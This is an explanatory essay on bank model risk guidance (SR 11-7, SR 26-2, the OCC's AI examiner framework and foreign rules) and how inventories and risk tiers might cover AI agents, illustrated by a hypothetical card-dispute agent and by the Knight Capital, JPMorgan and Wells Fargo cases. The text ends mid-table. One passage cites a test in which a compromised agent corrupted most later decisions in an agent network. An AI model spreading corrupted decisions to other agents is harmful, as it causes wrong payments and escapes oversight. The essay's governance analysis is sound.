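# Bank model risk management as a guide to inventorying and tiering AI agents

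## Models, model risk and bank supervision

Model risk management is the set of policies, people and checks a bank uses to limit harm from its quantitative models. Banks use these models to decide whom to lend to, value what they own and work out how much capital they need. They list the models, rank them by risk, have people who did not build a model test it, and test it again when the model or its use changes. Organisations that run AI agents (systems in which an AI model chooses and carries out steps through tools such as databases, email or payment systems) now face much the same task. Written guidance for banks on how to do it goes back to at least 2000.

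Three federal agencies supervise US banks and write that guidance. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury, supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises bank holding companies and the state-chartered banks that are its members. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises state-chartered banks that are not Federal Reserve members.

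### What a bank model does

In the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (April 2026), the agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The guidance is usually called SR 26-2, after the Federal Reserve letter that carried it. The OCC's *Risk Modeling* (2000) divides every model into three parts: an input part for data and assumptions, a processing part that holds the theory and the computer code, and a reporting part that turns the result into something a manager can use.

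A credit score, for example, summarizes facts about a borrower, such as missed payments and how much of a card limit is already in use. Statisticians use the records of many past borrowers to estimate how strongly each fact was associated with default. The model then weights these facts for a new applicant and adds them up to produce the score. A lender might approve everyone above 680 and send the rest to a loan officer. This use requires the score to rank applicants correctly by risk, but not to give each applicant's exact chance of default.

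Value-at-risk, or VaR, estimates the trading loss that a bank should exceed only rarely, and the amount has to be right. Let L be the loss on the bank's trading positions over the next day. The 99% VaR is the amount V for which P(L > V) = 1%. If V is $10 million, the bank should lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in a hundred, or two or three days a year. One common way to find V is to calculate what today's positions would have gained or lost on each of several hundred past days, then take the loss that only the worst 1% of those days exceed.

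Banks use value at risk (VaR) to decide how much capital to hold against their trading. *Model Risk Management* (2021), the OCC's booklet for its examiners, explains this use and also warns that errors can pass along a chain of models. VaR starts from the current value of the positions, which often comes from separate pricing models, so a pricing error also affects the capital figure.

### Two sources of model risk

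Model risk is the possibility of harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or is used wrongly. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, identifies both causes and notes that even a sound model can cause harm if it is misused.

Fundamental errors can enter a model at any stage, from the choice of theory to the code. Mortgage lenders, for example, need to forecast how many borrowers will repay early at each level of interest rates, because early repayment ends the interest income. The OCC advised banks to compare this forecast with actual repayments every month. If repayments respond more sharply to rates than projected for several months in a row, the forecast is systematically wrong, and so is every loan valuation that relies on it. The agency said that one of the largest sources of such errors was people using statistical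 methods they had not been trained to use.

Incorrect use is harder to catch because checking the arithmetic does not reveal it. The OCC's example in 2000 was a manager who mistakes a model's risk estimate for the worst possible loss. A 99% VaR of $10 million means the bank should lose no more than $10 million on 99% of days. On the other 1%, it could lose $11 million or $200 million. A board that sets aside $10 million believing the bank cannot lose more has misused an accurate model. SR 11-7 adds the case of a model used outside the setting it was built for. A bank may do this on purpose, for example by applying a credit score fitted to salaried cardholders to small firms, or it may happen unnoticed as customers and markets change.

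The OCC reported in 2000 that it had seen several cases in which a bank seriously hurt its profits and reputation by relying on wrong model estimates or reading correct ones too broadly. It had seen many more in which banks escaped large losses only by luck. It gave no names or totals. Supervisory findings are mostly confidential, so outsiders rarely have more than summaries like this one for judging how common the problem is.

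### Examiners, guidance and matters requiring attention

Examiners are agency staff who inspect banks. They are legally entitled to a bank's internal records, which for models means design documents, test results, validation reports and minutes of meetings where managers discussed the models. They send their findings to the bank in a letter or a Report of Examination, and they rate the bank.

Bank supervisors issue both regulations and guidance. A regulation is legally binding, and the agency normally proposes it in public and takes comments before adopting it. Guidance describes what an agency considers sound practice. SR 11-7 and SR 26-2 are both guidance and are not formally binding. The agencies issued them without a round of public comment, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's memo *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

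When examiners want a bank to fix something, they issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal written demand addressed to its board and management. The OCC's *Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a manual for examiners, limits each demand to one concern and prescribes five elements: concern, cause, consequence, corrective action and commitment. Suppose a bank loosened its lending standards without updating its credit score and took heavy losses. The concern is that the bank kept lending on an outdated score. The cause might be that nobody told the model's developers about the new standards, and the consequence is further losses. The corrective action is to rebuild and retest the score, and the commitment names the person who will do it and the date. Examiners close the matter once they confirm that the fix is in place and works.

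Since August 2026, a joint rule has limited the OCC and FDIC to issuing a matter requiring attention in two situations, according to the OCC's summary, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026). In the first, the bank has departed from generally accepted standards of prudent operation in a way that has materially harmed its finances, or could reasonably be expected to harm them or to cause the deposit insurance fund a loss. In the second, the bank has actually violated a banking law. The OCC tells its examiners to use matters requiring attention only for substantive violations. For lesser weaknesses, examiners can offer a "supervisory observation", which the bank is free to ignore. More serious conduct, where material harm is likely or has already happened, can lead to enforcement such as a cease-and-desist order. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has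 adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's client alert *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

Some objections to the change apply directly to model risk management, which consists mostly of procedures and records. According to the rule's text in the Federal Register (2026), some commenters regarded weak policies and procedures as early signs of financial trouble and feared that examiners would no longer act on risks in time. The agencies replied that the commenters had not demonstrated this link and that the agencies' own supervisory experience did not support it. Their reply included no data on this point.

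### The three lines of defence

Banks usually divide responsibility for a model among three groups, called the three lines of defence. The OCC set out their duties in its 2021 booklet.

The business that uses a model owns it. If the cards department uses a credit score to make lending decisions, that department is responsible for how the score performs. It must ensure that the score goes through validation and approval, and promptly report new or changed models.

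Staff in the risk function check the model independently of the people who built or use it, and they need the authority to restrict its use. They can let a business start using the model before validation is complete, but only temporarily and with other controls, such as a deadline for the missing work or a limit on use.

Internal auditors review whether the risk function did its checks properly and on time, and whether the bank's list of models is accurate and complete. They do not repeat the tests. They report to the board or its audit committee.

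The OCC acknowledged that people who can build complicated models and people who can test them have very similar skills and so tend to consult each other informally, which can undermine the independence of the check. Small banks often cannot separate the two groups at all, so the OCC suggested that they send disagreements to a management committee, with the manager in charge of both groups typically not voting. In SR 26-2, the agencies no longer prescribe a particular structure. They write that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how the bank is organised.

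### The guidance from 2000 to 2026

*Risk Modeling*, issued on 30 May 2000 as OCC Bulletin 2000-16, dealt mainly with validation. It already called for a catalogue of each bank's models, reviewers as independent as possible of the builders, and controls on who could change the code. The FDIC (2005) still described it as the primary source of formal guidance on model governance.

SR 11-7 followed on 4 April 2011, and the OCC issued the same text as Bulletin 2011-12. The two agencies widened the subject from validation to the whole life of a model, including its development and use, and to the duties of the board. The FDIC adopted the guidance in 2017, chiefly for banks with at least $1 billion in assets. The OCC's 2021 booklet turned the guidance into instructions for examiners. In it, the OCC also considered it sound practice for a bank to keep an inventory of its AI uses and identify the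 level of risk of each, whether or not the bank classed the AI system as a model.

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in total assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks with many complex models. Sullivan & Cromwell suggests that the figure comes from the OCC's threshold for community banks. The OCC withdrew its 2021 booklet on the same day (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026).

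SR 26-2 leaves out generative and agentic AI. The OCC addressed them on 4 November 2026 in a bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026), which came with a framework for examiners. The bulletin calls AI "super intelligence", or SI.

The United Kingdom's Prudential Regulation Authority sets out its model risk principles for banks in supervisory statement SS1/23, in force since May 2024. Guideline E-23 on model risk, from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, takes effect in May 2027.

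### What an AI agent consists of

To compare agents with bank models, suppose a bank runs an agent that handles disputed card payments. The agent reads a customer's claim, looks up the account and can issue a provisional credit of up to $500, which is money the customer gets back while the bank investigates. Like other agents, it has five main parts.

| Part | What it is | In the card-dispute agent |
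|---|---|---|
| Base model | The general-purpose AI model that interprets text and selects the next step | A language model that the bank buys from a vendor |
| Instructions | Standing text that the model receives with every case | The bank's policy on disputes, and the cases that belong with an employee |
| Tools | Programs that the agent can call | Account lookup; issuing a credit |
| Permissions | Limits that other software enforces on the tools | Access to the claimant's account only; no credit above $500 |
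| Memory | Information that carries over from one step or case to the next | Notes on this claim and on the customer's earlier ones |

Suppose a customer writes that she does not recognise a $180 charge from an online shop. The base model receives her message with the instructions and any notes in memory, and produces a request to look up her account. The lookup tool returns her recent transactions. The model compares them with her claim, and if the charge fits the bank's policy, it produces a second request for a $180 credit. The payment software checks the amount against the limit and pays.

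That last check shows why permissions and instructions need separate rows. A limit in the payment software that blocks credits above $500 applies whatever the model produces, whereas an instruction forbidding them works only if the model follows it.

Both sources of model risk apply to the dispute agent. It might make an error, such as mistaking a forgotten subscription renewal for fraud. The bank might also use it incorrectly, for example on business accounts that nobody considered when writing its instructions. Unlike a credit score, which changes nothing until a person or another program acts on it, the agent can move money itself.

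The OCC's (2026) examiner framework therefore begins with the actions a system or agent may take. The OCC uses the word "agent" more broadly, to include systems that follow fixed rules. It warns that a simple rules-based agent authorized to start transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts.

### The order in which a model meets the practices

The bank first enters the model in its inventory, a record of the models it has in use or under development, because it cannot check models it does not know about. It then assigns the model a risk tier, which determines how much the bank checks it.

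Validation means finding out whether the model performs as expected and where its limits lie. It normally happens before first use. Revalidation repeats that work after a set period, or after a change in the model, its data or its use. For the card-dispute agent, such a change could be a new base model from the vendor, an edited paragraph in the instructions or an increase in the credit limit from $500 to $1,000.

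## Whether an AI agent counts as a model

Before a bank can put its card-dispute agent through model risk management, it has to decide whether the agent is a model. If it is, the bank's validators test it. If the bank classes it as ordinary software, the technology department tests it, mostly for bugs and outages, and perhaps nobody independent checks whether its decisions are good. Regulators in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada define "model" differently, so the agent's status depends on which definition the bank uses.

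### Four definitions

Under SR 11-7, the 2011 US guidance, a model was a quantitative method, system or approach that applied statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs could be qualitative, even an expert's opinion, as long as the output was quantitative. The definition covered a wide range of methods, so an analyst's spreadsheet that projected losses from last year's figures and a guess about growth could qualify.

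The agencies narrowed the definition of a model in April 2026. In SR 26-2 they added the word "complex", without defining it, and dropped techniques, assumptions and mathematical theories, leaving only statistical, economic or financial theories. They also excluded simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet calculations, and deterministic rule-based software (which always gives the same output for the same input) if no such theory underlies its design or use. That condition leaves some room for dispute. A rule that declines everyone with a credit score below 680 is deterministic, but if a statistician picked 680 from default records, a theory arguably underlies it.

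The UK's SS1/23 begins its definition of a model in nearly the same words as SR 11-7, but requires the method to turn input data into "output", which can be quantitative or qualitative. The Prudential Regulation Authority also asks banks to consider applying the relevant parts of model risk management to complex rule-based methods that are not models but materially affect business decisions. SS1/23 applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate regulatory capital.

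Canada's regulator published the final Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027 for all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers. The guideline defines a model as an application of theoretical, empirical or judgmental assumptions or statistical techniques that processes input data to generate results. The definition explicitly includes AI and machine-learning methods, and the results need not be numbers.

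Whether an AI agent counts as a model depends mostly on the requirement that a model produce a quantitative estimate. A letter to a customer is not an estimate, and neither is a decision to pay her $180. The underlying language model does produce quantitative estimates by statistical means, since it calculates a probability for each possible next word, but the bank uses the letter or the payment, not those probabilities.

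Banks had already faced this difficulty with software that scans transactions for signs of money laundering, which may run on fixed rules, statistics or both. In 2021 the US agencies issued a statement that left each bank to decide whether to class its own system as a model. The OCC rescinded that statement along with SR 11-7.

### What footnote 3 leaves out and keeps in

SR 26-2 excludes AI agents in a four-sentence footnote to its definition of a model. The Federal Reserve and the other two agencies give as their reason that "Generative AI and agentic AI models are novel and rapidly evolving." They define neither generative AI, which produces new text, images or code, nor agentic AI, but they call both models. The exclusion therefore does not rest on a finding that such systems fail the definition.

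The second sentence draws the consequence and puts both kinds of AI outside the guidance.

In the third sentence, the agencies add that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for any tool, process or system that the guidance does not cover. So a tool's being out of scope does not excuse the bank from controlling it. This applies not only to AI but also to the spreadsheets and rule-based software that the definition excludes.

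Under the fourth, the principles still apply to traditional statistical and quantitative models and to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, such as a neural network that scores card payments for fraud.

The interagency guidance can apply to only part of a system. Suppose the card-dispute agent looks up a fraud score before it pays a claim. The guidance covers how to validate the score, but it doesn't cover the agent that reads the score and issues the credit.

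### The OCC's examiner framework

The OCC's framework of 4 November 2026 covers much of what the footnote left out. The OCC notes in the framework's first footnote that SR 26-2's principles apply to AI that is neither generative nor agentic. It concludes that the new framework is "more applicable" to generative and agentic AI, but does not limit the framework to them.

The OCC wrote the document for examiners reviewing how banks use AI in ordinary business, from credit decisions to customer service. It has sixteen components, grouped under purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Examiners may use it to find AI-specific points that existing practices could miss, but they should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, so a wrong credit issued by the dispute agent remains an operational or compliance problem. The OCC plans to update the framework regularly. It also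 discloses that AI helped prepare the text, which a human then reviewed, edited and approved.

The OCC's framework carries less weight than ordinary guidance. It sets no supervisory expectations, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess their own AI use against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Banks will probably still read it closely. It gives insight into what examiners may consider, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

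Model risk management becomes relevant again through one of the components. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC suggests that some model risk management principles may be instructive for developing, validating and monitoring AI systems. A bank may adapt how often it does this work, how much the work covers and how independent the reviewers are. The reasons for adapting include how fast the system changes, whether its outputs vary, and how far it relies on a vendor's continuously updated model, all of which apply to the card-dispute agent.

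The framework fills the gap only for OCC-supervised banks. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published its own questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

### The promised request for information

When the OCC (2026) announced SR 26-2 on 17 April, it added that the three agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future". Such a request invites public comment and imposes no rules. This one would cover model risk management generally and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. In *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), the law firm Goodwin took the plan as a sign that formal guidance was coming.

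By early December the agencies had apparently not published the request on AI. They had announced its subject but none of its questions. Neither the OCC's *2026 News Releases* (2026), which runs to 4 December, nor its *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which runs to 2 December, lists the request. Both list other joint consultations, including one from September on managing the risks of outside suppliers, which matters to any bank that rents its base model. The agencies extended its comment period in November.

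In June, The Daily Record (2026) reported from unnamed sources that regulators were asking banks, in writing and in conversation, how they used AI, but were not yet prescribing anything.

### Four cases

A bank's disputes department might use these four tools. The first is an analyst's spreadsheet that projects next quarter's losses by adding 5% to last quarter's. The second is a payment bot that follows fixed rules and refunds any amount up to $500 once a merchant has confirmed a return. The third is a chatbot built on a language model that drafts letters to customers, which employees check and send. The fourth is the card-dispute agent. No regulator has ruled on these cases, but the wording of the texts suggests the following answers.

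| Case | SR 11-7 | SR 26-2 | SS1/23 | E-23 | OCC examiner framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet | Arguably a model | Out: simple arithmetic | Arguably a model | Arguably a model | Not its subject |
| Payment bot | Out: no estimate | Out: fixed rules with no theory behind them | Not a model, but some controls may apply if it is complex and material | Arguable | Relevant, because it can start transactions |
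| Letter-drafting chatbot | Doubtful: the output is text | Out: generative AI | A model | A model | Covered; lower risk while staff check the drafts |
| Card-dispute agent | Doubtful: the output is an action | Out: agentic AI | The base model is a model; tools and permissions are unclear | As under SS1/23 | Covered, with attention to what it may do |

SR 26-2 covers none of the four. The spreadsheet and the bot are too simple, and the chatbot and the agent are too new. Neither reason has much to do with how much damage each could cause. An employee uses what the spreadsheet and the chatbot produce, and may notice a silly number or a wrong name. The bot and the agent pay people directly. The bot uses no statistical theory, but if a faulty update made it refund the same $500 purchase 10,000 times overnight, the bank would lose $5 million.

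The payment bot's place under the OCC framework is less certain than its row suggests. The OCC refers to the definition of AI in federal law, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. The definition also describes these systems as using "model inference" to formulate options, which a bot with fixed rules doesn't do. But the OCC's warning about simple rules-based agents fits the bot exactly, so an examiner following that warning would look at the bot even though the statute might not lead them to.

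### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, an American broker-dealer, lost more than $460 million in one morning through software that did not produce estimates. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, described the incident in an October 2013 order.

Knight's order router split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. In late July 2012 the firm was installing new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a marker carried on each order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the code that counted completed child orders to determine when Power Peg should stop, and it did not retest the function afterwards.

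A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work, and nobody did. When the market opened, orders with the reused flag reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg, which sent child orders without detecting that the parent orders were already complete.

While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight's router sent millions of orders in about 45 minutes and obtained over 4 million executions in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. The firm ended up about $3.5 billion long in 80 of the stocks and $3.15 billion short in the other 74. Before the opening, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error involving Power Peg, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. During the incident, staff made things worse by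 removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

SR 11-7 did not apply to Knight, which was not a bank. Even if a bank had owned the router, the guidance's definition of a model probably would not have covered it, because the router turned orders into other orders and produced no quantitative estimate. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule, which requires any broker-dealer with access to an exchange to keep controls that limit its financial exposure, whatever kind of software places the orders.

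The Knight case shows that the harm a system can do may bear little relation to how sophisticated its calculations are. It does not show that a better definition prevents accidents, because the market access rule covered Knight's router and Knight still had no control that stopped it in time. The card-dispute agent could fail in a similar way. A new version of its instructions could reach some servers and not others, or a tool could change its behaviour even though the base model had not changed since validation.

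### The argument over the exclusion

Supporters of footnote 3 say that the old guidance did not fit the new technology and that examiners had been applying it anyway. In a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2026) on 1 May, Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, said that supervisors had over time stretched the guidance beyond its original purpose. She expected other risk-management and governance practices to support banks in adopting generative and agentic AI. Bank trade groups have an interest in this argument. The American Bankers Association welcomed the new text as making room for responsible innovation, and the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, has complained that examiners sometimes apply outdated expectations to AI, which makes banks hesitant, as PYMNTS reported.

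The complaint about fit has some merit. A validator of a credit score can examine the borrowers' records behind it and the reasons for each variable. A bank that rents a language model usually cannot see the training data, and no economic theory explains why the model classified a particular claim as fraud. But this argument is stronger against SR 11-7 than against its successor, SR 26-2. There the agencies accept that comparing a model with others may be more practical than evaluating its theory, and that vendors may keep their code and data private. The agencies could have applied guidance this flexible to AI agents if they had wanted to.

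The main objection is that regulators removed one framework without replacing it. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, accepts that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models was slowing careful deployment, and that removing the friction made sense. But it notes that SR 11-7 gave each model a named owner and an independent validator, whereas agents often work in networks where one agent's output becomes the next one's input, so a bad decision can spread before anyone is clearly responsible for it.

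The article supports this with two figures. In a test by the company Galileo AI, a single compromised agent corrupted 87% of later decisions within four hours. The article does not describe the test, so the number is hard to apply to a bank. A Deloitte report found that close to three-quarters of companies planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years, but only 21% had a mature way of governing them. This is better evidence of a governance gap, though it covers companies in general.

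The exclusion also creates an awkward incentive. If a bank replaces its fraud score with a language model that produces a written assessment of each transaction, SR 26-2 no longer covers the function, even though its behaviour has become harder to predict.

The exclusion from SR 26-2 has removed very little legal duty. The agencies say that failing to follow the guidance will not in itself bring supervisory criticism, but that violations of law and unsafe or unsound practices still can. A bank that lets an agent pay thousands of false claims is therefore open to criticism whether or not the agent is a "model". The exclusion does deprive banks' risk staff of a shared written account of good practice that they could show to a busy manager. The OCC's November framework only partly replaces it, because it is addressed to examiners.

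Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, reads the exclusion as an admission that the technology is moving too fast for definitive guidance, but argues that banks still have to deal with its risks. State attorneys general have gone further, and by September they wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction from the banking agencies (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

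Patrick Harker, a Wharton School professor who led the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia from 2015 to 2025, doubts that examiners need to wait for new rules on AI. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026) wrote that federal guidance has stopped short of issuing any, but that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely.

The OCC's framework is consistent with that view, since it has examiners use practices they already know, such as validation, vendor checks and internal audit. An existing template helps most when an examiner is already in the bank asking questions, and less when the bank is deciding, months earlier, whether the dispute agent needs an independent review. The limits that the OCC and FDIC placed in August on matters requiring attention also make it harder for examiners to insist on that review before anything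 has gone wrong.

### How it computes or what it can do

Defining models by how they compute has two advantages. The method determines which tests make sense and who is competent to run them. A credit score needs someone who can compare predicted with actual defaults, expertise that a refund rule doesn't require. This definition also keeps the list short. A large bank has thousands of scripts that can write to a database, and counting everything able to act as a model would give validators more than they could review.

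But a definition based on how a system computes goes out of date quickly. The agencies had to leave two classes of AI out of their 2026 text because the technology was changing too fast. Such a definition also divides the dispute agent in the wrong place, separating a fraud score that cannot pay anyone from an agent that can. Permission to act is a more stable criterion. If the vendor replaces the base model, the agent computes differently but can still issue credits of up to $500.

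A definition based only on action would exclude models that matter. A value-at-risk model moves no money, but a wrong figure from it can leave a bank with too little capital. A workable test has to count both what the system does by itself and what people do because of its output. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025), a research centre at the London School of Economics, comes close to this when it urges supervisors to focus more on outcomes than on processes. It lists the ability to execute actions among the properties that distinguish generative AI from earlier banking technology, and warns that the risk of misclassifying AI is high.

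It is better to base the decision to govern a system on its consequences, and the choice of tests on how it computes its results. The bank would then govern both the payment bot and the dispute agent, because either can pay out $500 with no employee involved. The bot follows fixed rules, so the bank can test every branch and confirm that each version reached every server. The agent may respond differently to the same claim on different occasions, a trait of generative and agentic AI that the Consumer Bankers Association's *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking* singles out. The bank therefore has to submit each test claim many times and count how often the agent pays when it should not.

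## The inventory

A model inventory lists a bank's models with enough detail on each to judge its risk. Banks also keep similar lists of software and vendors, but neither shows which decisions depend on a given calculation. The technology department's software asset list records programs, versions, licences and the machines they run on, mainly so that staff can install updates and pay for the right number of licences. The purchasing department's vendor list records suppliers and contracts.

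Suppose a bank buys a credit score from one company and uses it to approve credit cards, set card limits and price car loans. The vendor list has one line for the company, but the inventory might need three entries, because a score that ranks card applicants well could rank car buyers badly. An analyst's spreadsheet for forecasting losses doesn't appear on the vendor list, and the software list shows only that the analyst has a spreadsheet program.

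The card-dispute agent would probably be on both lists, as an application on one and as a contract with an AI company on the other. Somebody could read both entries and still not learn that the agent can credit a customer $500 without anyone's approval.

### The fields, from SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

SR 11-7, whose text the FDIC (2024) also published, gave the fullest official description of an inventory. Each line of business could keep its own inventory, but the bank had to make a specific party responsible for a firm-wide one, so that it could judge its model risk as a whole. The inventory covered models that were in use, under development or recently retired.

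The entry for a model that scores card applicants would begin with the model's purpose, the products it was designed for, its actual or expected use, and any restrictions. These fields are most useful when compared. If the stated purpose is to score salaried card applicants but the actual use includes loans to small firms, the bank has found a misuse without testing the model.

The next fields cover the type and source of the inputs, the underlying components (which may include other models), and the outputs and their intended uses. A bank can use these fields to trace an error. If a credit bureau changes how it reports missed payments, staff can search the inputs field for every model that relies on that data.

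The remaining fields are about condition and responsibility:

- whether the model is working properly, and when someone last updated it
- exceptions to policy, such as permission to use the score before validation is complete
- the people responsible for developing and validating it
- the dates of completed and planned validation work
- how long the bank expects the model to remain valid

SR 11-7 also had a rule that any variation of a model that warrants its own validation gets a separate inventory entry, with a cross-reference to the other variations.

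The OCC's 2021 booklet, since withdrawn, added to the list an identifier and version number, whether the bank or an outside company built the model, and whether one model's result feeds another. It also added the model's status, its level of risk, any open problems and any "overlays", meaning manual adjustments to the model's results. The OCC considered it typical of sound risk management to inventory all quantitative tools, including those that did not meet the definition of a model.

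In two sentences on the inventory, SR 26-2, issued by the Federal Reserve and the other agencies, describes keeping comprehensive information on models as "common industry practice" and says an effective inventory contains enough information to understand model risk, both for individual models and in aggregate. It doesn't specify which fields to include. It also drops the earlier guidance's provisions on recently retired models, responsibility for the firm-wide list, and model variations. The paragraph on internal audit no longer mentions the inventory.

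A bank can still keep every old field, and many probably will, since their software and procedures already include them. But a risk manager who wants a busy department to fill in twenty fields can no longer point to an official text that names them. The agencies still assume that a list exists. They accept that risk management for an immaterial model may consist of identifying it and watching for conditions that would make it material, which is hard to do for a model nobody has written down. Dropping retired models from the inventory is harder to defend, because Knight Capital's losses came from a function that the firm had stopped using nine years earlier and left on its servers.

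### How banks try to make the list complete

An inventory begins with model owners, who have to report new models. Banks usually back this up with attestations, in which each department head signs a statement once or twice a year that the department's entries are correct and complete.

An attestation takes little effort, and it gives the bank someone to go back to if an unlisted model turns up later. But the head of a department may not know that an analyst built a forecasting spreadsheet last spring. Listing a model also creates work, because validators will ask for documents and may restrict its use, so an owner who is unsure whether something counts as a model has a reason to decide that it doesn't.

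Searches can find items that owners forgot or chose not to report. For spreadsheets, a program scans shared drives and flags files with many formulas, macros or links to other files. Staff then ask the owners of the flagged files whether anyone uses the results to make a decision. Most of the files turn out to be harmless, so searches take up a lot of staff time. A scan also misses files on drives it can't read and tools that run on a supplier's website. Purchase records help find the supplier's tools, since somebody is usually paying for them.

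A merger can add hundreds of models at once. The OCC noted in 2021 that risk assessments in mergers often start with the target bank's inventory and with agreeing on a common definition of a model. If one bank counts spreadsheets as models and the other doesn't, their combined total means little.

Internal auditors then check the list for accuracy and completeness. To check accuracy, an auditor picks entries from the list and compares them with the models themselves. This can't reveal a model that is missing from the list, so to check completeness the auditor starts outside it, for example with the figures in a report to the lending committee, and traces each one back to whatever produced it. If a figure came from a model with no entry, the list is incomplete.

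Two independent searches also allow a rough estimate of how much both have missed. Ecologists use the method to count fish. Suppose attestations produce 60 tools and a file scan finds 50, with 40 on both lists. The scan found 40 of the 60 attested tools, or two-thirds. If it finds two-thirds of all tools, then 50 is two-thirds of the total:

N ≈ (60 × 50) / 40 = 75

The two lists together contain 70 different tools, so about five are probably missing. The estimate assumes that being on one list doesn't make a tool more likely to be on the other. In a bank it often does, because a well-run department both attests carefully and keeps its files where a scan can read them. In that case, more than five tools are missing.

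### JPMorgan's missing trading venues

The best-documented recent case of an incomplete list at a large bank concerns trading venues rather than models. Banks must watch their own and their clients' trading for signs of market manipulation. To do that, JPMorgan Chase needed a complete list of the exchanges and electronic platforms where it was active, and trading data from each.

JPMorgan had neither in full. According to the OCC's *Consent Order* of March 2024, the bank's surveillance programme had been deficient since at least 2019, with gaps in venue coverage and inadequate venue governance and data controls. As a result, the bank failed to monitor billions of instances of trading activity on at least 30 venues around the world. It paid a $250 million penalty and neither admitted nor denied the findings. A Federal Reserve fine brought the total to $348 million, according to InvestmentNews'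 *JPMorgan fined $348M for falling short on trading surveillance*. JPMorgan said its review of the missing data found no employee misconduct and no harm to clients or the market.

In May 2024 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, ordered the bank's securities arm to pay $200 million. The firm had not configured certain data feeds to send its surveillance tools complete records of trades and orders. It discovered the gaps in 2021 while connecting to a new exchange, as Markets Media reported from the order. This time the firm admitted the facts about the extent and causes of the gaps (CFTC, 2024).

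So there were two kinds of gap. A venue could be missing from coverage altogether, or the bank could be receiving only some of its data. Checking that every venue is on a list would find only the first kind. To find the second, someone has to compare the number of orders at the exchange with the number that reached the surveillance system. Similarly, a bank could list its dispute agent correctly and still have a monitoring system that receives records from only seven of the eight servers the agent runs on.

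The remedy largely concerned the bank's list of venues. Under a companion order, the bank needed the regulator's non-objection before it could add new venues, according to the OCC (2024). The bank later reported completing improvements to its corporate and investment bank's "venue inventory", as quoted by CeFPro Connect. The OCC ended the order on 30 March 2026 without giving a reason, according to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan Released From OCC Order Over Trading Surveillance Gaps* (2026).

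### Wells Fargo's mortgage-modification tool

The second case involves the kind of calculation tool that belongs on a bank's list of quantitative tools. Wells Fargo used it to decide whether borrowers in trouble qualified for a mortgage modification, meaning easier terms that could let them keep their homes. The bank described an error in the tool in its quarterly report to investors in August 2018.

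The tool overstated the attorneys' fees in the calculation for some borrowers in foreclosure. The inflated figure made some of them appear not to qualify for a modification, although they did not pay the wrong fees. The bank estimated that between April 2010 and October 2015, when it corrected the error, it had wrongly denied or failed to offer a modification to about 625 customers. It completed the foreclosure in about 400 of these cases. It set aside $8 million for compensation, or about $12,800 per customer.

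A wider review then found related errors, some of which lasted until April 2018. In its next quarterly report, in November, Wells Fargo raised the estimates to about 870 customers and 545 foreclosures.

The tool appears to have applied the mortgage programmes' rules to each borrower's figures, so it may not have met the definition of a model even under SR 11-7. Wells Fargo did not say in its reports whether the tool was on any inventory, and the case does not prove that a missing entry caused the harm. A complete entry would have given a reviewer the source of the fee figure and the name of someone to ask about it, but the reviewer would still have had to recalculate some borrowers' fees by hand to find the error. The case is stronger evidence for listing tools at all, because a bank that listed only statistical models would have had no routine reason to look at this one for five years.

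### What one entry should stand for

It is usually clear what an inventory entry for a credit score refers to, but an entry for an AI agent could refer to the base model, the configured agent (the base model with its instructions, tools, permissions and memory), a deployment of that agent for a particular group of customers, or a single running copy.

Suppose the bank rents one language model and builds 30 agents on it. One is the dispute agent, which the bank uses for personal cards and, after a small pilot, for small-business cards. On a busy morning, 200 copies of it run at once, each handling a different claim.

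| One entry per | What goes wrong | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
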